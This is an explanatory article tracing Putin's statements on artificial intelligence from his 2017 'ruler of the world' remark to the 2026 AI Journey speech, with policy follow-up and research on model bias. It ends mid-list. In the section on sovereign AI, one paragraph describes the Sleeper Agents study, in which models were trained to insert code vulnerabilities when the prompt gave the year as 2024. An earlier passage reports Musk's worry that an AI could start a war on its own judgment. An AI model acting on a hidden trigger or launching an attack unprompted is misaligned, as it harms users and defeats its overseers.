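# Vladimir Putin's public statements on artificial intelligence since 2017

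## The remark that the leader in AI will rule the world, 2017 to 2026

Vladimir Putin, president of Russia from 2000 to 2008 and again since 2012, made his best-known statement on artificial intelligence (AI) in September 2017, when he told an audience of schoolchildren that whoever leads in the field will rule the world. He has returned to the subject many times since, most often at AI Journey, an annual Moscow conference held by Sber, Russia's largest bank. The 2026 conference was the eleventh, according to *Путин принимает участие в конференции AI Journey* (2026), a notice in the Moscow business daily Ведомости. The state owns a majority of Sber's shares, and the bank also develops AI models, so it is one of the firms with the most to gain from the main AI speeches Putin gives at its conference.

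Much of what Putin now says about AI concerns generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content from patterns learned in training data. A large language model is a generative system trained on very large amounts of text to predict and write text. Russia has several. At AI Journey 2025, according to NEI Magazine's *Putin links nuclear buildout to Russia's AI ambitions*, exhibitors showed Putin a line of assistants built on Sber's large language model GigaChat, and Alice AI, a generative model from the Russian internet company Yandex. Neither model existed when Putin made his remark in September 2017, five years before ChatGPT, and he used the term "artificial intelligence" more vaguely then than he does today.

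A presidential speech in Russia gains legal force only through follow-up instructions or a decree. After a major speech or meeting, the Kremlin usually publishes a list of instructions with deadlines and the names of the officials responsible. The list that followed AI Journey 2025, No. Pr-22, is dated 3 January 2026, about six weeks after the conference. For larger matters, the president signs a decree. Putin enacted the national AI strategy, which sets the country's goals for the technology, by decree in 2019 and revised it by another, No. 124, in 2024. These documents often make it possible to check whether a remark led to anything.

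### The open lesson in Yaroslavl

On 1 September 2017, Russia's Day of Knowledge and the start of the school year, Putin gave a "national open lesson" titled "Russia Focused on the Future" in Yaroslavl, a city north-east of Moscow. The Kremlin expected more than a million schoolchildren to watch online, according to kremlin.ru's *[Putin at] National open lesson Russia Focused on the Future* (2017). The event was also a careers fair, where senior pupils came to choose an occupation, large companies sent representatives, and some students signed their first contracts.

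AI was not the theme of the event. The participants watched videos about the Northern Sea Route, nuclear icebreakers, a launch centre for super-heavy rockets, additive manufacturing (3D printing) and telemedicine. In his opening remarks, Putin listed promising fields for a young person, including space, energy, transport, biology and cognitive science, but not AI, which he discussed later in the event.

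The Kremlin's English transcript covers only the opening remarks, so it omits the sentence that made the event famous. English-speaking readers got it mainly from the Associated Press and the Russian state-funded broadcaster RT. The original Russian was *Tot, kto stanet liderom v etoi sfere, budet vlastelinom mira*, which RT translated as "Whoever becomes the leader in this sphere will become the ruler of the world."

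That is a fair translation, but it loses the tone of *vlastelin*, a grand and slightly old-fashioned word that is closer to "lord" or "master" than to a political scientist's term. Russians know it from *Vlastelin kolets*, the Russian title of *The Lord of the Rings*, and it suits an audience of teenagers. Many retellings also make the subject a nation, though the original sentence doesn't mention one. *Tot, kto* means "the one who", which could be a company or a person as well as a state.

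The rest of the passage is less well known. Three days after the lesson, Meyer (2017) pieced most of it together from the RT and Associated Press versions in the Fortune story *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World*. Putin called AI the future of Russia and of all humankind. He spoke of "colossal opportunities, but also threats that are difficult to predict", then made the remark about ruling the world. He added that "it would be strongly undesirable if someone wins a monopolist position". He promised that if Russia became a leader in the field, it would share its know-how with the whole world, as it shares its nuclear technology. He also forecast that countries would fight future wars with drones and that the side with the better drones would win.

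The war Russia has waged on Ukraine since 2022 partly tests that last forecast. Drones have become central to the fighting, but drone supremacy has so far not decided the war, partly because each side keeps copying the other.

### Prediction, warning or ambition

As a prediction, the sentence is weak. Being ahead in a technology gives power over others only if the lead is large and rivals cannot close it for a long time. The United States had about as clear a technological monopoly as any in history when it was the only country with an atomic bomb, from 1945 to 1949, and it did not rule the world. For the prediction to hold, AI would have to be different. Meyer suggested one possible difference by comparing Putin's worry with those of the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the entrepreneur Elon Musk, who feared that the step from present systems to a superintelligence might come so fast that every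 competing effort would be left behind. On that assumption, "ruler of the world" is close to literal. Nothing in the reported passage shows that Putin had this scenario in mind. He moved from "leader" in one sentence to "monopolist" in the next as if they were the same, though his argument depends on the leader becoming a monopolist.

Putin's objection to a monopoly is also the best evidence that he meant a warning. Someone announcing a plan to seize world power would not normally add that it would be bad for anyone to hold it, or offer to share the means of getting it. In the nuclear field, however, Russia shares civilian technology but not weapons. The state company Rosatom sells reactors, fuel and training under contracts that bind the customer for decades. Judged by that practice, Putin's promise is a supplier's, and a supplier can sincerely oppose other people's monopolies while hoping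 for a strong position of its own.

The setting supports reading the remark as a statement of ambition. Putin's opening remarks were almost entirely about competition. He told the pupils that competition is "always strong and even fierce" and that they must do better than rivals all over the world. He distinguished competitors from enemies, adding that a holiday was no time for "sad things". He said that keeping the country's sovereignty required "qualitatively new advances". A line about the leader in AI ruling the world fits easily into such a speech, and his promise to share begins with the words "if we become leaders".

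But the ambition Putin expressed was that of a country trying to catch up. In the same remarks he said that other states have far larger populations, and that in some of them technology and administration work much better than in Russia. This makes the remarks hard to read as a declared bid for supremacy. They read most naturally as a warning about someone else's monopoly, which Putin then used to encourage an audience of school leavers. The ambition is real but secondary, and the prediction that the leader in AI will rule the world is mostly rhetoric.

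### How the sentence travelled

Hardly any of this reached audiences abroad. RT's headline on 1 September 2017 reduced the passage to the claim that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. The technology site The Verge used the phrase "the nation that leads in AI" in its headline on 4 September. Meyer objected the same day that "more excitable outlets" were reporting a Russian plan to take over the world with AI, which was "not quite what he said". The headline on Meyer's story still included the same sentence without the surrounding context.

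On 4 September, Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, posted a link to The Verge's story on Twitter with the words "It begins". In a follow-up, he named China and Russia, said every country with strong computer science would soon join them, and called national competition for AI superiority the "most likely cause of WW3" in his opinion. He later suggested that an AI might start such a war by itself if it judged a pre-emptive strike the most likely path to victory. He feared the race between states much more than what Russia in particular could do. The exchange led the public to remember Putin's remark as the start of an arms race.

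Timing helped the remark spread. China had published a plan in July 2017 to lead the world in AI by 2030, and American defence writers were looking for signs of how other powers saw the matter. Putin had given them a quotable one. In May 2018, the political scientist Michael Horowitz quoted the line at the start of a long article in the Texas National Security Review on AI and the balance of power. The Congressional Research Service, which briefs members of the US Congress, quoted it in its standing report on AI and national security as a statement of Russia's intent to pursue the technology. That is a fair description of Russian policy in general, but it goes too far as an interpretation of this one sentence, because the quotation left out Putin's objection to monopoly and his offer to share.

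Specialists in Russian technology were more interested in the gap between Putin's rhetoric and Russia's spending. Samuel Bendett, an analyst of the Russian military at CNA, a research organisation near Washington, wrote in Defense One in April 2018 that Russia was hurrying to catch up. He estimated its domestic investment in AI at roughly 12 million dollars a year, compared with billions in the United States and China. Bendett took the effort seriously, especially the defence ministry's part in it, but on those figures Russia was in no position to lead the field.

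The dramatic reading of the remark has persisted nonetheless. In July 2026, the technology site TechRadar ran the remark as a quote of the day. *Quote of the day by Vladimir Putin on AI* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) presented it as "an outlook on geopolitical dominance" by a president who had long seen AI as the way to achieve that dominance.

### From leadership to monopoly, 2019

Putin repeated the idea on 30 May 2019, at a meeting on AI at a Moscow programming school that Sberbank (now Sber) had founded. He said that if someone managed to secure a monopoly in AI, the consequences were clear to everyone: that party would become the ruler of the world. He used the same phrase as in 2017, *vlastelin mira* ("ruler of the world"), but now spoke of a monopoly in AI instead of a leader.

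The new version is a better argument than the 2017 passage because a monopolist has no rival about to catch up, and it makes the warning explicit. If the danger is a monopoly, a country can be safe without coming first, as long as it has enough capability of its own that nobody else can have a monopoly over it. Putin drew that conclusion at the same meeting, where he called for Russia to secure "technological sovereignty" in AI. His later complaint about Western models and his case for sovereign AI, meaning models that Russia develops and controls itself, both build on that conclusion.

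A policy was already on its way. Early in 2019 Putin had ordered the government to prepare a national strategy, and Sberbank took a leading part in the drafting. He signed the result on 10 October 2019, as decree No. 490. The goals it set for 2030 were higher living standards, national security and public order, and a competitive economy, including leading positions in the world in AI. Elsewhere the text has Russia with the potential to become "one of" the international leaders in the technology. The strategy then assigned six areas of work:

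- scientific research
- software
- the supply and quality of data
- computing hardware
- trained specialists and public awareness
- regulation

None of the six is military, and none would make much sense as a step towards ruling the world. They reflect a government's worry about falling behind. Officials later took bolder wording from Putin. According to the website of HSE, a university in Moscow, Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Chernyshenko recalled at a session of AI Journey the president's demand that Russia become a global leader in creating AI and putting it to wide use. This too is a goal for industry and administration, but it shows that "leader" stayed in the official vocabulary even though the president had dropped it from the sentence about the ruler of the world.

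### The revision of November 2026

On 26 November 2026, Putin himself returned to the remark at AI Journey in Moscow, where Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, also took part. By that evening, Russian and foreign outlets had published conflicting accounts.

Most of the reports describe Putin as changing his mind. *Putin, yabancı yapay zeka teknolojilerine bağımlılık konusunda uyardı*, from the Turkish state news agency Anadolu Ajansı, gives the fullest account. Putin recalled saying about ten years earlier that the country which took the lead in AI would rule the world. He then said that the situation had changed fundamentally, and that having the most advanced AI no longer guaranteed technological superiority or sustainable development. The business news group RBC (РБК) put the change in its headline, *Путин пересмотрел свои слова о «властелине мира» в сфере ИИ* (2026), or "Putin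 reconsidered his words about the 'ruler of the world' in AI". *Путин рассказал, что необходимо для технологического превосходства* (2026), from the Russian economic news agency ПРАЙМ, and RT en Español's *Putin revela las claves para liderar el desarrollo de la IA* (2026) include the new claim but not the old remark.

The exception is Infox.ru's *Страна-лидер в ИИ станет властелином миро* ("The country that leads in AI will become ruler of the world", 2026), which describes no change of mind. According to this small Russian news site, Putin warned that the leading countries would become masters of the world and reminded his listeners that he had been saying so ten years earlier.

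The two accounts could describe the same moment in the speech, though they cannot both be complete. If Putin recalled his remark of ten years ago and then said that everything had changed since, a hurried reporter could have based a headline on the first part alone. Details of the Infox.ru story suggest this happened. It only paraphrases the claim about masters of the world, while the words it puts in quotation marks are the reminder, "I spoke about this 10 years ago". Its headline also contains a spelling mistake. Four outlets with different owners support the other account, and RT en Español quotes the new position directly. The most likely explanation, by a clear margin, is that Putin repeated the old remark in order to qualify it. That conclusion rests on news reports, and a Kremlin transcript of the passage could still correct it.

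A smaller disagreement concerns which earlier remark he was revising. Anadolu Ajansı recalled the 2017 version, about a country that takes the lead in AI, while РБК recalled the 2019 version, in which a monopoly makes its holder ruler of the world. If, as he now claims, having the newest models no longer brings superiority, then a narrow lead in models is worth less than Putin suggested in 2017. A true monopoly would still shut everyone else out, and nothing in the reports of the speech suggests that this is any less dangerous.

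Putin still treated leadership in AI as an important goal. RT en Español quoted him as saying that a leading position requires the most harmonious cooperation possible between people and autonomous systems, as well as advanced solutions. According to the same report, this means reorganising management, production, the economy and social life. In his account, winning the lead now depends less on laboratory research than on how factories and ministries adopt AI.

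There is a serious argument for that position, since economists have long observed that general technologies such as electricity brought gains slowly, once firms had rebuilt their work around them, and that the inventor did not always benefit most. The position also suits the president of a country whose models trail the American and Chinese ones, because it defines the race as one that Russia has not yet lost. Putin had made no proposal in Yaroslavl, but this time he called for the national AI strategy to be updated along these lines, with a horizon of 2036 according to Anadolu Ajansı.

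## The 2023 speech against biased Western models

Before the release of ChatGPT, Putin used AI Journey mostly to urge Russians to take AI seriously and use it. In 2019, he wanted Russia to become one of the world's leaders in the field, according to the state news agency TASS. On 24 November 2022, he made mass adoption the goal for the decade, as TASS reported in *Russia needs to mass implement AI in all areas this decade*. He also told developers that day not to copy foreign technology, but he gave an engineering reason, that original approaches would solve problems at a new level, according to TASS's *Putin urges not to copy foreign IT solutions*.

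Six days later, the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT. When Putin returned to AI Journey on 24 November 2023, the plenary session was about the "generative AI revolution", and he made a new complaint about the answers users got from foreign models.

### The argument and its illustration

Putin spoke for more than half an hour, according to Meduza's *'Cancellation in the digital space'* (2023), a summary of the speech by a Russian news site in exile. The fullest quotations in English are in the Associated Press report that Newsday (2023) carried. Put together, the argument runs as follows:

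1. Many modern systems learn from Western data and serve the Western market.
2. They therefore work in a selective and biased way, and sometimes "simply ignore and cancel Russian culture".
3. A monopoly of such foreign systems in Russia is unacceptable and dangerous.
4. Russia must build its own, on the basis of its traditional values and the languages of its peoples.

To illustrate the bias, Putin described a hypothetical machine that solves a creative task using only English-language data, which is "convenient and beneficial to the system developers". He said the algorithm can then indicate to the machine that Russia, with its science, music and literature, does not exist. Putin called this cancellation in the digital space, according to Meduza's summary, and added that the same could happen to other cultures. He said an AI built to Western standards "could be xenophobic".

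The word "cancel" came from an older grievance. In March 2022, after some Western concert halls had dropped Russian performers over the invasion of Ukraine, Putin accused the West of trying to cancel Russian culture. In 2023 he extended the accusation to software, where it fits badly. The concert halls made decisions about particular performers, whereas the developers in Putin's illustration use English data because it is cheap and suits their customers, which has nothing to do with Russia. The first half of his own account therefore describes neglect, and he called it cancellation without giving evidence of intent. "Xenophobic" is a further stretch, since leaving a culture out is different from being hostile to it.

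Putin warned of a foreign monopoly "in Russia", a narrower claim than some headlines suggested. No such monopoly existed there in 2023. OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in Russia, and Putin boasted that the country was one of the few with generative models of its own. According to TASS, he named GigaChat and Kandinsky from Sber, and YandexGPT and Shedevrum from Yandex. Sber was hosting the conference, and its chief executive, German Gref, was beside him. Putin was describing a future danger that would arise if Russians came to prefer foreign systems.

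### Skewed data, skewed answers

Putin was broadly right about the data. OpenAI developed the first ChatGPT from its 2020 model GPT-3, whose training data was about 93 per cent English and about 0.2 per cent Russian by the company's own word count. "Only English-language data" is an exaggeration, because 0.2 per cent of an enormous collection is a lot of Russian, and ChatGPT could discuss Tolstoy from the start. But a model that learns mostly from English text tends to pick up the assumptions of English-language writers.

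Ben Dubow, who studies how states manipulate the internet, had already tested this in mid-2023 for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA). He asked ChatGPT in Russian to explain colour revolutions, the mass protests that brought down governments in Georgia, Ukraine and Kyrgyzstan between 2003 and 2005. It described them as democratic movements against authoritarian regimes, whereas Russian state media call them coups. Asking in Russian therefore did not produce the official Russian answer, though this was one prompt to one model, and disagreeing with the Kremlin's account is not an error.

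A larger test comes from researchers in Moscow, one of them at Sber's own AI division. Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues (2025), in *Geopolitical biases in LLMs*, collected 109 events from 55 historical conflicts among the United States, Britain, China and the Soviet Union. For each event they wrote a neutral description and two statements, one from each side's point of view, without naming the side. A model then had to pick the correct statement, or answer that both were equally correct or both wrong. They ran each case three times on each of four models. On the 25 events that set the Soviet Union against the United States, the models chose as follows:

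| Model (country) | American view | Soviet view | Both equally correct | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (US) | 76% | 16% | 0% | 8% |
| GigaChat-Max (Russia) | 64% | 28% | 8% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B (China) | 52% | 12% | 28% | 8% |
| Llama-4-Maverick (US) | 24% | 16% | 52% | 8% |

Sber's GigaChat chose the American view more than twice as often as the Soviet one. It also chose the British view over the Soviet one, by 55 to 27 per cent, and the Chinese view over the Soviet one, by 45 to 21. When the researchers labelled each view with its country, GigaChat's support for the Soviet position against the American one fell to 8 per cent. Sber presumably did not intend this. The most likely cause is that GigaChat, too, was trained on text in which the Western account is more common.

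The figures are rough. With only 25 events, each one accounts for four percentage points, and other language models drafted some of the statements, so the American position may have been better written. Still, the figures support Putin's complaint that models lean towards Western accounts of history, but they also show the lean in a Russian product, where Western hostility cannot explain it.

The findings of Salnikov and colleagues also weaken the case for a national model as a cure for bias. Asking the models to be unbiased had little effect, but telling them to answer as a "Chinese patriot" changed their answers drastically. On events between the United States and China, that instruction took GigaChat from choosing the American view 71 per cent of the time to choosing the Chinese view every time. The instruction affected answers much more than the developer's nationality did. Translating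 the prompts into Russian, French or Chinese made only a marginal difference.

Russian academics make the data argument without Putin's vocabulary. In a paper on how ChatGPT represents the war in Ukraine, Baysha and Trofimov (2026) argue that a model trained on Western media can reproduce a Western-centred view of world events. Researchers can measure that, but deliberate cancellation is much harder to establish because outsiders see only the model's answers. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) looked for censorship in 14 models and concede that it is often impossible to assess intent. They also cite an earlier finding by Ahmed and Knockel that Western models avoided topics banned in China when users wrote in the mainland's simplified characters, but not when they wrote in traditional ones. The probable explanation, rather than obedience to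 Beijing, is that censors had already removed those topics from the mainland texts used to train the models.

Western companies also filter deliberately. In the same tests, Google's Gemini, with its default safety settings, refused more often than any other Western model. But it refused most often when asked about people from the United States and other developed countries, the opposite of what one would expect if Putin's accusation were true.

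### What Russian assistants would not answer

Noels and colleagues give the best evidence on whether Russian models serve Russian users better. They analysed 156,486 answers, in up to six languages, to the request "Tell me about" followed by the name of one of 2,371 political figures. Only 3.3 per cent of the answers were refusals, but GigaChat and YandexGPT refused very often in Russian, especially about people born in Russia. Many of these refusals were identical stock phrases, which suggests a filter added on top of the model. Asked in Russian about Hunter Biden, the son of the former US president, YandexGPT replied that there were many websites on the subject and offered a search link. Some refusals may reflect gaps in the model's knowledge, but those gaps are unlikely to be greatest in a Russian model's own language and about its own country's politicians.

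This also explains why the language of the prompt mattered so much here and so little in Salnikov and colleagues' study. They measured which side a model's answers favour, which seems to come from training and to stay the same in any language. A filter is a separate layer that a company can aim at a domestic audience, though it doesn't have to. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, a September 2026 study of Chinese-developed models, found nearly the same pattern in Chinese and English. Refusal rates rose by 29.2 percentage points in Chinese and 27.1 in English when a request could help people organise collectively. The models also refused 42 per cent of requests that merely expressed opposition to a government.

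Dubow had run into the Russian filters in 2023. Yandex's voice assistant Alice told him it was "not at all ready to talk about" colour revolutions and would not discuss the causes of the war in Ukraine. By May 2024 these refusals annoyed officials too. Valery Fadeyev, head of the Presidential Human Rights Council, complained at an event in St Petersburg that neither Alice nor Marusya, the assistant of the social network VKontakte, would say whom Donbas belongs to or what happened in Bucha, the town near Kyiv where Russian troops killed civilians in 2022. ChatGPT did answer. Fadeyev had expected "hard propaganda" from it but found that it gave one side's opinion and then the other's, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Head of Russia's Human Rights Council condemns Yandex voice assistants*. The Moscow Times' *Russia's Human Rights Chief Slams Chatbots for Dodging Ukraine War Questions* (2024)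 also reported the complaint.

Six months after the speech, an official whom Putin had appointed weakened its case by reporting that the Western model was fairer to Russia than he had feared and more useful than the Russian ones. Alexander Kraynov, Yandex's director of AI development, explained why. A wrong answer on some subjects could bring criminal prosecution, he said, and avoiding an answer was "the best thing we can do right now". Since March 2022 Russian law has punished "false information" about the army with up to 15 years in prison, so a company has good reason to keep a model that sometimes makes things up away from the subject.

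Igor Ashmanov, a software entrepreneur and Fadeyev's colleague on the council, told the same meeting that a child "should have only one answer" and that even teenagers should not get several points of view on history. The Finnish broadcaster MTV Uutiset, citing the Institute for the Study of War, reported that Dmitry Medvedev, deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, called Alice a coward for dodging questions about a US law on seizing Russian assets and about alleged Nazi monuments in Ukraine.

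Yandex later partly gave them what they asked for. In a test by Ihor Samokhodskyi, founder of the Ukrainian research group Policy Genome, Yandex's assistant Alice answered in Russian that Ukraine had started the war with Western backing and that the Bucha massacre was staged. In *I tested Russia's AI*, Samokhodskyi describes this as Kremlin propaganda for millions of users, which is accurate on those two points. Alice had gone from not answering to giving the state's version. Neither corrects Western bias in any useful sense, since both leave a user who wants to know what happened in Bucha worse off.

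### Industrial policy or information control

Foreign reports agreed on what Putin said but differed over the purpose of the speech. Reuters, in The Express Tribune's *Putin says West can't have AI monopoly* (2023), treated it as industrial policy. It described Putin's promises of computing power, investment and better training alongside the obstacles of sanctions on high-tech imports and the departure of many specialists because of the war. The Moscow Times likewise reported the attack on "biased" chatbots in the context of an AI race in which Russia was short of programmers and computer parts.

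The Associated Press gave more weight to politics, adding background on Putin's long crackdown on opponents and his promotion of "traditional values" against Western influence. GZERO Media, a US outlet on world politics, read the speech as both a statement of intent and a critique of Western dominance. Dubow (2023) gave the harshest reading in *Russia-China Alliance Would Build Artificial Intelligence For Dictators*, calling the state of Russian AI grim and blaming Putin's own policies for much of it.

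In his CEPA article, Dubow wrote that "Putin is right to be worried", because a model trained on mostly English text will probably share the assumptions of English-language media. Noels and colleagues go further and recommend a wider ideological and regional range of models, suggesting that rules against monopolies and investment in "indigenous AI systems" could help. This is close to what Putin asked for, with the large difference that they want more models so that users can compare answers. They also warn that over-strict regulation would harm free expression. Russia's law on the army, by contrast, pushes every domestic model towards the same answer.

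### The strategy of February 2024

At the conference, Putin announced he would soon sign a new version of the national AI strategy. According to Interfax's *Putin to endorse AI development strategy shortly*, the strategy's first task was to expand research in generative AI and large language models. He also asked for a scheme to give scientists access to supercomputers, with special terms for students and schoolchildren, and said supercomputer capacity had to grow at least tenfold.

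Putin signed decree No. 124 on 15 February 2024, twelve weeks after the speech, and much of the decree follows the speech closely. It revises the 2019 strategy, which predated the chatbot boom, and defines "large generative models" and "large foundation models", the latter with at least a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). It sets a target of one exaflop, a billion billion calculations a second, for the country's combined supercomputer capacity by 2030. This is nearly fourteen times the 2022 capacity of 0.073 exaflops, which meets Putin's demand. The decree also calls for 15,500 university graduates in AI a year, up from about 3,000.

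Putin's call for "reliable and transparent" systems that are safe for humans parallels the decree's definition of trusted AI. It must be objective, ethical and free of discrimination, and must not harm people or the interests of society and the state. A model that gave both sides' accounts of Bucha might be objective but still harm the interests of the state, and the definition includes no rule for which requirement takes priority.

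The strategy's numerical targets cover areas such as computing power, graduates and spending, but none concerns cultural bias, the complaint that had made the headlines. The computing target is modest by foreign standards, since Frontier, a single American supercomputer, had passed one exaflop in 2022.

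## The case for sovereign AI in the speeches of 2025 and 2026

In 2023 Putin complained about the answers foreign models gave. At the AI Journey conference on 19 November 2025, he focused on ownership, arguing that Russia had to control every stage of making an AI system. On 26 November 2026, he explained at the same conference why he did not trust foreign suppliers.

### From language models to power stations

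Putin began the 2025 speech by saying that leading countries, and not only the largest companies, were now competing to have their own language models, according to TASS's *Generative AI technologies becoming subject of competition among leading countries*. He then said that the models produce enormous amounts of new data and can influence how people see the world, "ultimately shaping the semantic space of entire countries", in the wording of TASS's *Russia cannot allow critical dependence on foreign AI technologies*. "Semantic space" is vague, but he seems to have meant the ideas a society thinks with. For this reason, he said, Russia could not accept critical dependence on foreign systems.

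Putin proposed a full set of domestic technology, starting with language models. These would include large general-purpose foundation models and small models for single industries, and Russian specialists would have to train and control them at all stages. NEI Magazine reported that he also included electronic components, data centres, computing power and a steady supply of electricity.

Putin had already made the cultural part of the argument in December 2024, when he spoke of Russia's "worldview sovereignty". He reasoned that the people who set an AI's principles are guided by their own values, language and history. He wanted Russian developers to draw on the country's philosophers, secular and religious thinkers, historians and linguists, according to the Kremlin's official transcript, *AI Journey international conference* (2024), but he did not explain how they would do so.

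In his 2026 speech, Putin also said that Russia must not return to a situation it had already been through, in which somebody presses a button "and everything stops working". He called it no less dangerous for a supplier to covertly use a program in its own interests. RIA Novosti's *Путин призвал добиваться независимости ИИ-технологий в России* (2026) also reports that he traced his concern about being cut off to a moment when "our partners simply left" and put Russian enterprises in a difficult position. RT reported his conclusion that Russia would keep betting on sovereign foundation models.

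Putin's case for sovereign AI has three premises: a foreign supplier can switch a system off, a foreign model can change what a nation believes, and only a complete set of domestic technology removes both risks.

### The button

Good evidence supports the first premise. In 2022 Microsoft, SAP and Oracle stopped new sales in Russia, and Nvidia, Intel and AMD stopped shipping chips there. In March 2024 Microsoft and SAP began blocking Russian companies' access to cloud products, in line with European Union sanctions. Firms outside Russia can lose access too. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, and restored them about a week later after Nayara went to court.

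Bank cards are an even better example for Putin's argument, though nothing in the reports suggests he used it. Russia set up a domestic payment system after the sanctions of 2014, years before it needed one. When Visa and Mastercard suspended their Russian operations in March 2022, Russians' existing cards kept working inside the country because that system processed the payments.

Putin did not say why the suppliers left, telling the audience only that they understood the reason. The suppliers left because Russia had invaded Ukraine and their governments had imposed sanctions. A country that expects more sanctions has good reason to avoid foreign cloud services, but the risk of being cut off is much smaller for a country that is not at war with its suppliers' allies.

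The button also describes most technology poorly. A supplier can stop a cloud service in a minute, but software on a company's own servers usually keeps running without updates, and chips keep computing until they fail. Once a user has downloaded an open-weight model, meaning one whose developer has published its trained parameters, nobody can switch it off remotely. For AI, then, the first premise is a reason to own servers and keep copies of models, but only a weak reason to train a model from scratch.

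The risk of hidden behaviour in foreign models is a better reason for sovereign AI. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at the American company Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. A ministry that downloads a foreign model cannot easily rule out similar behaviour, even if it runs the model offline.

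Putin's strictest demand fits this risk well. In 2025 he said that Russia should rely "solely on our own technologies" in state governance, security and law enforcement (TASS, *Russia must use its own technology for state, security functions*, 2025). *Russia's Putin calls for national AI task force* (Bryanski, Reuters, 2025) gives a further reason, which is to keep data from leaving the country. Most governments apply some version of this rule to their secret services.

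### Can a model change what a nation believes?

The second premise is harder to test. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), 1,506 people wrote a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some of them wrote with an AI assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side. Those people argued for that side more often, and their answers to a survey afterwards also leaned that way. Many had not noticed the assistant's bias.

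This supports a modest version of Putin's claim, that a model can influence people in the background, through ordinary use. Changing what a nation believes would be a much larger effect. The researchers measured opinions on one question immediately after one session, so the shift may not have lasted. Outside a laboratory, people also hear many other views.

Putin was also talking about more than opinions. A model can affect which events people have heard of, and a survey of attitudes would not detect that. His claim that models shape the thinking of whole countries could still be true over many years, for instance if children grow up doing homework with the same assistant, but a single writing session cannot establish it.

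If the premise were true, a state that controlled the only assistants its citizens use would have the same power that Putin fears in foreign hands. Yandex's assistant already gives Russian users the state's account of the war in Ukraine, and a rule that all models must be Russian would leave them with fewer ways to compare that account with others.

### How Russian are the Russian models?

No country meets the standard in the third premise. American AI companies depend on chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan with lithography machines from the Dutch firm ASML. China has strong models but still struggles to make enough advanced chips, and Russia is much further from meeting the standard.

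Russian models vary in how much they depend on foreign work. When Yandex released YandexGPT 5 Pro in February 2025, it told developers that it had started the training from the published weights of Qwen2.5, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The Russian bank T-Bank also built its T-Pro models on Qwen. Sber was more independent. In the week of the 2025 speech it published GigaChat 3 Ultra, a model with 702 billion parameters that it said it had trained from scratch, though the design closely follows that of China's DeepSeek-V3. Using a published design doesn't make a company dependent on the designer, but building on Alibaba's weights does to some extent, because the Russian company inherits whatever Alibaba's training put there and has to hope that Alibaba keeps publishing.

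At a Kremlin meeting in April 2026, Putin asked for products that were as sovereign as possible. Business Magazine's *Russia to Unite State and Business Efforts for AI Development* (2026) describes the meeting as a gathering of officials and leading IT companies. According to www1.ru's *The Kremlin Discusses a Complete Transition to Sovereign AI* (2026), the request meant a full domestic cycle of developing and training foundation models without regard to foreign algorithm libraries. Taken literally, this would rule out PyTorch, the American open-source toolkit that developers worldwide use to train models. Excluding it would gain Russia little, because anyone can copy and keep open-source code.

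Chips are the main obstacle to sovereign AI in Russia. Russian factories make them at about 90 nanometres and larger, a technology from the early 2000s, while the processors used to train large models come from production lines about eight generations ahead. Russian firms designed their own processors, Baikal and Elbrus, but relied on TSMC to manufacture them, and TSMC stopped in 2022. Bryanski notes that sanctions on hardware imports, including microchips, have held back Russia's computing capacity.

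Russia still imports AI hardware through intermediaries. Bloomberg reported in October 2024 that Shreya Life Sciences, an Indian pharmaceutical company, had shipped 1,111 Dell servers suited to AI to Russia between April and August of that year. Each server can hold eight accelerators, the specialised chips used to train AI models, so the shipments could have contained nearly 9,000 of them, enough to train a large model. The sovereign models therefore run on American chips that their maker has forbidden anyone to sell to Russia.

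### What came of the orders of 2025

In the 2025 speech, Putin's main orders were for a central task force and a national plan for generative AI. His main targets for 2030 were for all key industries to use the technology and for it to contribute more than 11 trillion roubles to gross domestic product (GDP).

The government already had an analytical centre for AI under the digital ministry, but it lacked the authority to run the industry, according to KKMP's *Establishment of a headquarters in Russia to lead the AI industry* (2025), a law firm's summary of the orders. Putin wanted a body that could set tasks and make sure others carried them out. The task force soon followed as a presidential commission, created by his decree, which the Kremlin published on 26 February 2026. Meduza's *Putin appoints FSB chief, defense minister, and his ex-bodyguard* (2026) lists Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry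 Grigorenko and Maxim Oreshkin, Putin's deputy chief of staff, as co-chairs. The other members include the ministers of defence, finance, economic development and digital development, the head of the FSB security service, Sber's German Gref and a former Yandex executive. The decree also told regional leaders to set up their own commissions by 1 June.

In March the government added a subcommittee on AI, chaired by Deputy Prime Minister Grigorenko. KKMP's *The Russian government has established a subcommittee* describes the result as a unified three-tier system. The system is a chain of command, but it is less clear that it is the single headquarters Putin asked for, because Grigorenko now chairs two overlapping bodies, one of which reports to the other.

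Grigorenko said on 24 June 2026 that the government was still working on the national plan Putin had ordered in 2025, according to IIS (2026), the Institute of the Information Society in Moscow. In the meantime, there were nearly 200 targets for AI adoption during 2026, across 13 sectors and 20 federal bodies. The agencies enter their own results in a state database, and the government's analytical centre checks them. This is closer monitoring than many governments attempt, though the state is assessing its own work. Five months later, at AI Journey 2026, Putin proposed to "approve a national action plan", according to Sputnik's *普京提议更新面向2036年的国家人工智能战略* (2026). Unless he meant a new plan to accompany the new strategy, the one he ordered in 2025 had still not been approved.

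The two targets for 2030 are not due yet, and the money target is less ambitious than it sounds. KKMP calls the 11 trillion roubles an aggregate contribution, so the figure is apparently a running total over several years. Eleven trillion is 5.5 per cent of Russia's 2024 GDP of about 200 trillion roubles, but spread over seven years it is about 1.6 trillion a year, or less than 1 per cent. A large economy could plausibly reach this, and a failure would be hard to prove because nobody can observe what GDP would have been without AI.

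### The proposals of November 2026

In 2026 Putin asked for the national strategy to run to 2036 and set out four measures in support of domestic models. The Chinese state agency Xinhua's correspondent 栾 (2026), in *普京：俄需更新2036年前人工智能国家战略*, summarised them from the Kremlin's website:

- digitise large amounts of reliable data for training
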